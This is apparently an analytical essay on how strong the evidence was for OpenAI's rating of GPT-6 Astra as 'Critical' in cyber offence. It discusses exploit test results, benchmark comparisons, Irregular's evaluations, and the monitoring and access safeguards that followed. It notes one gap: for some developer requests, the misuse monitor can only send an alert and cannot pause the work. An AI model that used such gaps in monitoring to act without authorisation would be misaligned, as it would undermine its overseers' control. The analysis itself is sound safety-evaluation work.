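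The "Critical" threshold is also a problem. When OpenAI planned its safeguards, it considered three disasters: a worm in widely deployed software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. The browser and operating-system results bear directly on the first but are much weaker evidence about the other two, which would also require an attacker to move through an unfamiliar organisation's systems.

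OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" long tests on real targets, "including" the browser and the operating system. It doesn't say how many targets they tried, how many attempts they made or how often Astra failed. Suppose Astra can break into 10% of such targets. The chance of at least two successes would be 1% if the experts tried two targets and 61% if they tried twenty. A reader who sees only the successes can't tell these cases apart.

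Even if the experts tried only two targets and Astra beat both, the exact 95% interval for its success rate would be 16% to 100%. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the product names until the maintainers have fixed the flaws. But it could publish the number of targets and failures now, because those figures would give an attacker almost no help.

### A demonstration as grounds for a grade

OpenAI's definition depends on what a model "can" do, which one genuine success is enough to show. This standard is sensible for exploits because an attacker who obtains one working exploit for a popular browser can use it against many people, so it may not matter much if the model failed 49 times first. NSA exploits caused damage this way in WannaCry and NotPetya, where other attackers only had to reuse them.

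Break-ins to company networks are different because each company has its own accounts, configuration and mistakes, so an attacker usually has to redo much of the work for each victim. The success rate therefore largely determines how many companies are breached. This makes a demonstration better evidence for the first route to Critical than for the second.

It still has two weaknesses as evidence for the first route. "Many" requires a number of separate demonstrations, and OpenAI has described only two on hardened products. The cost of each success is also unknown, because OpenAI hasn't published a price for the browser attack or for any failed runs. The browser attack took 41 hours with up to 64 subagents, so it may have used as many as 2,600 subagent-hours. If each success costs millions, only governments and the richest criminals could afford to repeat it.

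### Irregular's finding on hardened targets

Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI included this finding in its system card, next to its claim that Astra meets a definition requiring exploits in many hardened systems.

Both statements can be true because the targets differed. Irregular ran its browser challenge with the content sandbox switched off, so even a perfect result couldn't have shown that Astra can escape one. OpenAI's experts tested a browser that still had its sandbox, and then the official release. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and OpenAI doesn't publish its configurations, so the browser OpenAI calls hardened might not meet Irregular's standard.

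OpenAI's experts asked whether Astra could compromise a particular product given enough time, while Irregular ran a large set of challenges and counted both successes and failures. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the Elite band, but seven failures are weak evidence of inability. If the seven are a fair sample of such targets, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share that Astra can solve is 0% to 41%.

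The conditions in OpenAI's tests favoured success. Astra had web access, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet. Expert supervision also mattered, apart from any hints, because an automated test would probably have stopped at the first success, which was against the less protected copy of the browser.

Running OpenAI's expert-led set-up on Irregular's seven Elite challenges would largely settle the question. If Astra solved several, the earlier failures would have come mostly from limited time or support. If it solved none, OpenAI's two successes would look more like exceptions.

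On the published evidence, Astra can break into some hardened products, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it can break into many. The designation was still a reasonable safety decision, because wrongly calling Astra High would probably have been worse. However, OpenAI could apply the same words more strictly to a future model and decide that two products are too few. Outsiders can't check whether it is consistent until it gives a number for "many".

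### Why two other GPT-6 models stayed at High

On September 22, OpenAI graded two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High but below Critical. The table compares their results with those of Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 34.2% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | 11.6% | 22.1% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
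| V8 flaws from June to August | 0% | 5.5% | 5.5% or 11.5% | 31.5% or 39.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

The High grade covers a wide range of ability. On SEC-bench Pro, the gap between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, both High, is seven times the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The last two rows better support a boundary just below Astra. A difference as large as the one on Sandbox Bench would be very unlikely if Astra and the other models were equally good (p = 0.004 for each comparison).

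OpenAI gave Astra's score on the recent V8 flaws as 39.0% on its launch page and 31.5% in the later addition to the system card. It doesn't explain the difference. Both scores are far above those of the High models.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol below Critical mainly because it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already graded High. GPT-6 Luna did worse. OpenAI relied on automated tests for both GPT-6 models and described no expert-led tests. Grading a weaker model this way takes little work, but any mistake in the grade of GPT-5.6 Sol carries over to the GPT-6 models.

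The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to question that grade. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models researchers investigated afterward, and the break-in looks relevant to the second route to Critical. It may not meet the definition, because hundreds of agents took part and nobody has established that the systems were hardened. But OpenAI didn't discuss what the break-in implied for the High grade when it repeated that grade on August 7.

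### What the Critical designation changed

OpenAI did most of the work on safeguards before it designated Astra Critical. After the August 7 announcement, it tightened its internal security, and by September 1 it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient for a public release despite the Critical grade, and it released the model on September 3, two days after the designation. *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model.

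Some of the delays had a different cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had already paused certain training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted the main one on August 28, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it announced the designation.

Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and began monitoring all of its tool use, with staff on call who could stop a run. New versions also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely as coding agents. For outside users, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a conversation if the model seems to be acting without authorisation. Some requests from software developers carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause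 the work.

Access limits greatly affected what people could do with Astra. Only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Defenders need both kinds of work, so much of the harm from the restrictions falls on those without Daybreak Blue.

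Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated Critical. AISI's Zero Energy results for both Astra models provided the kind of evidence that had been scarcest in September: successful attacks on a whole network with only a general objective. The range's defences had gaps, so it is still open to dispute whether it counts as a hardened target under the second route.
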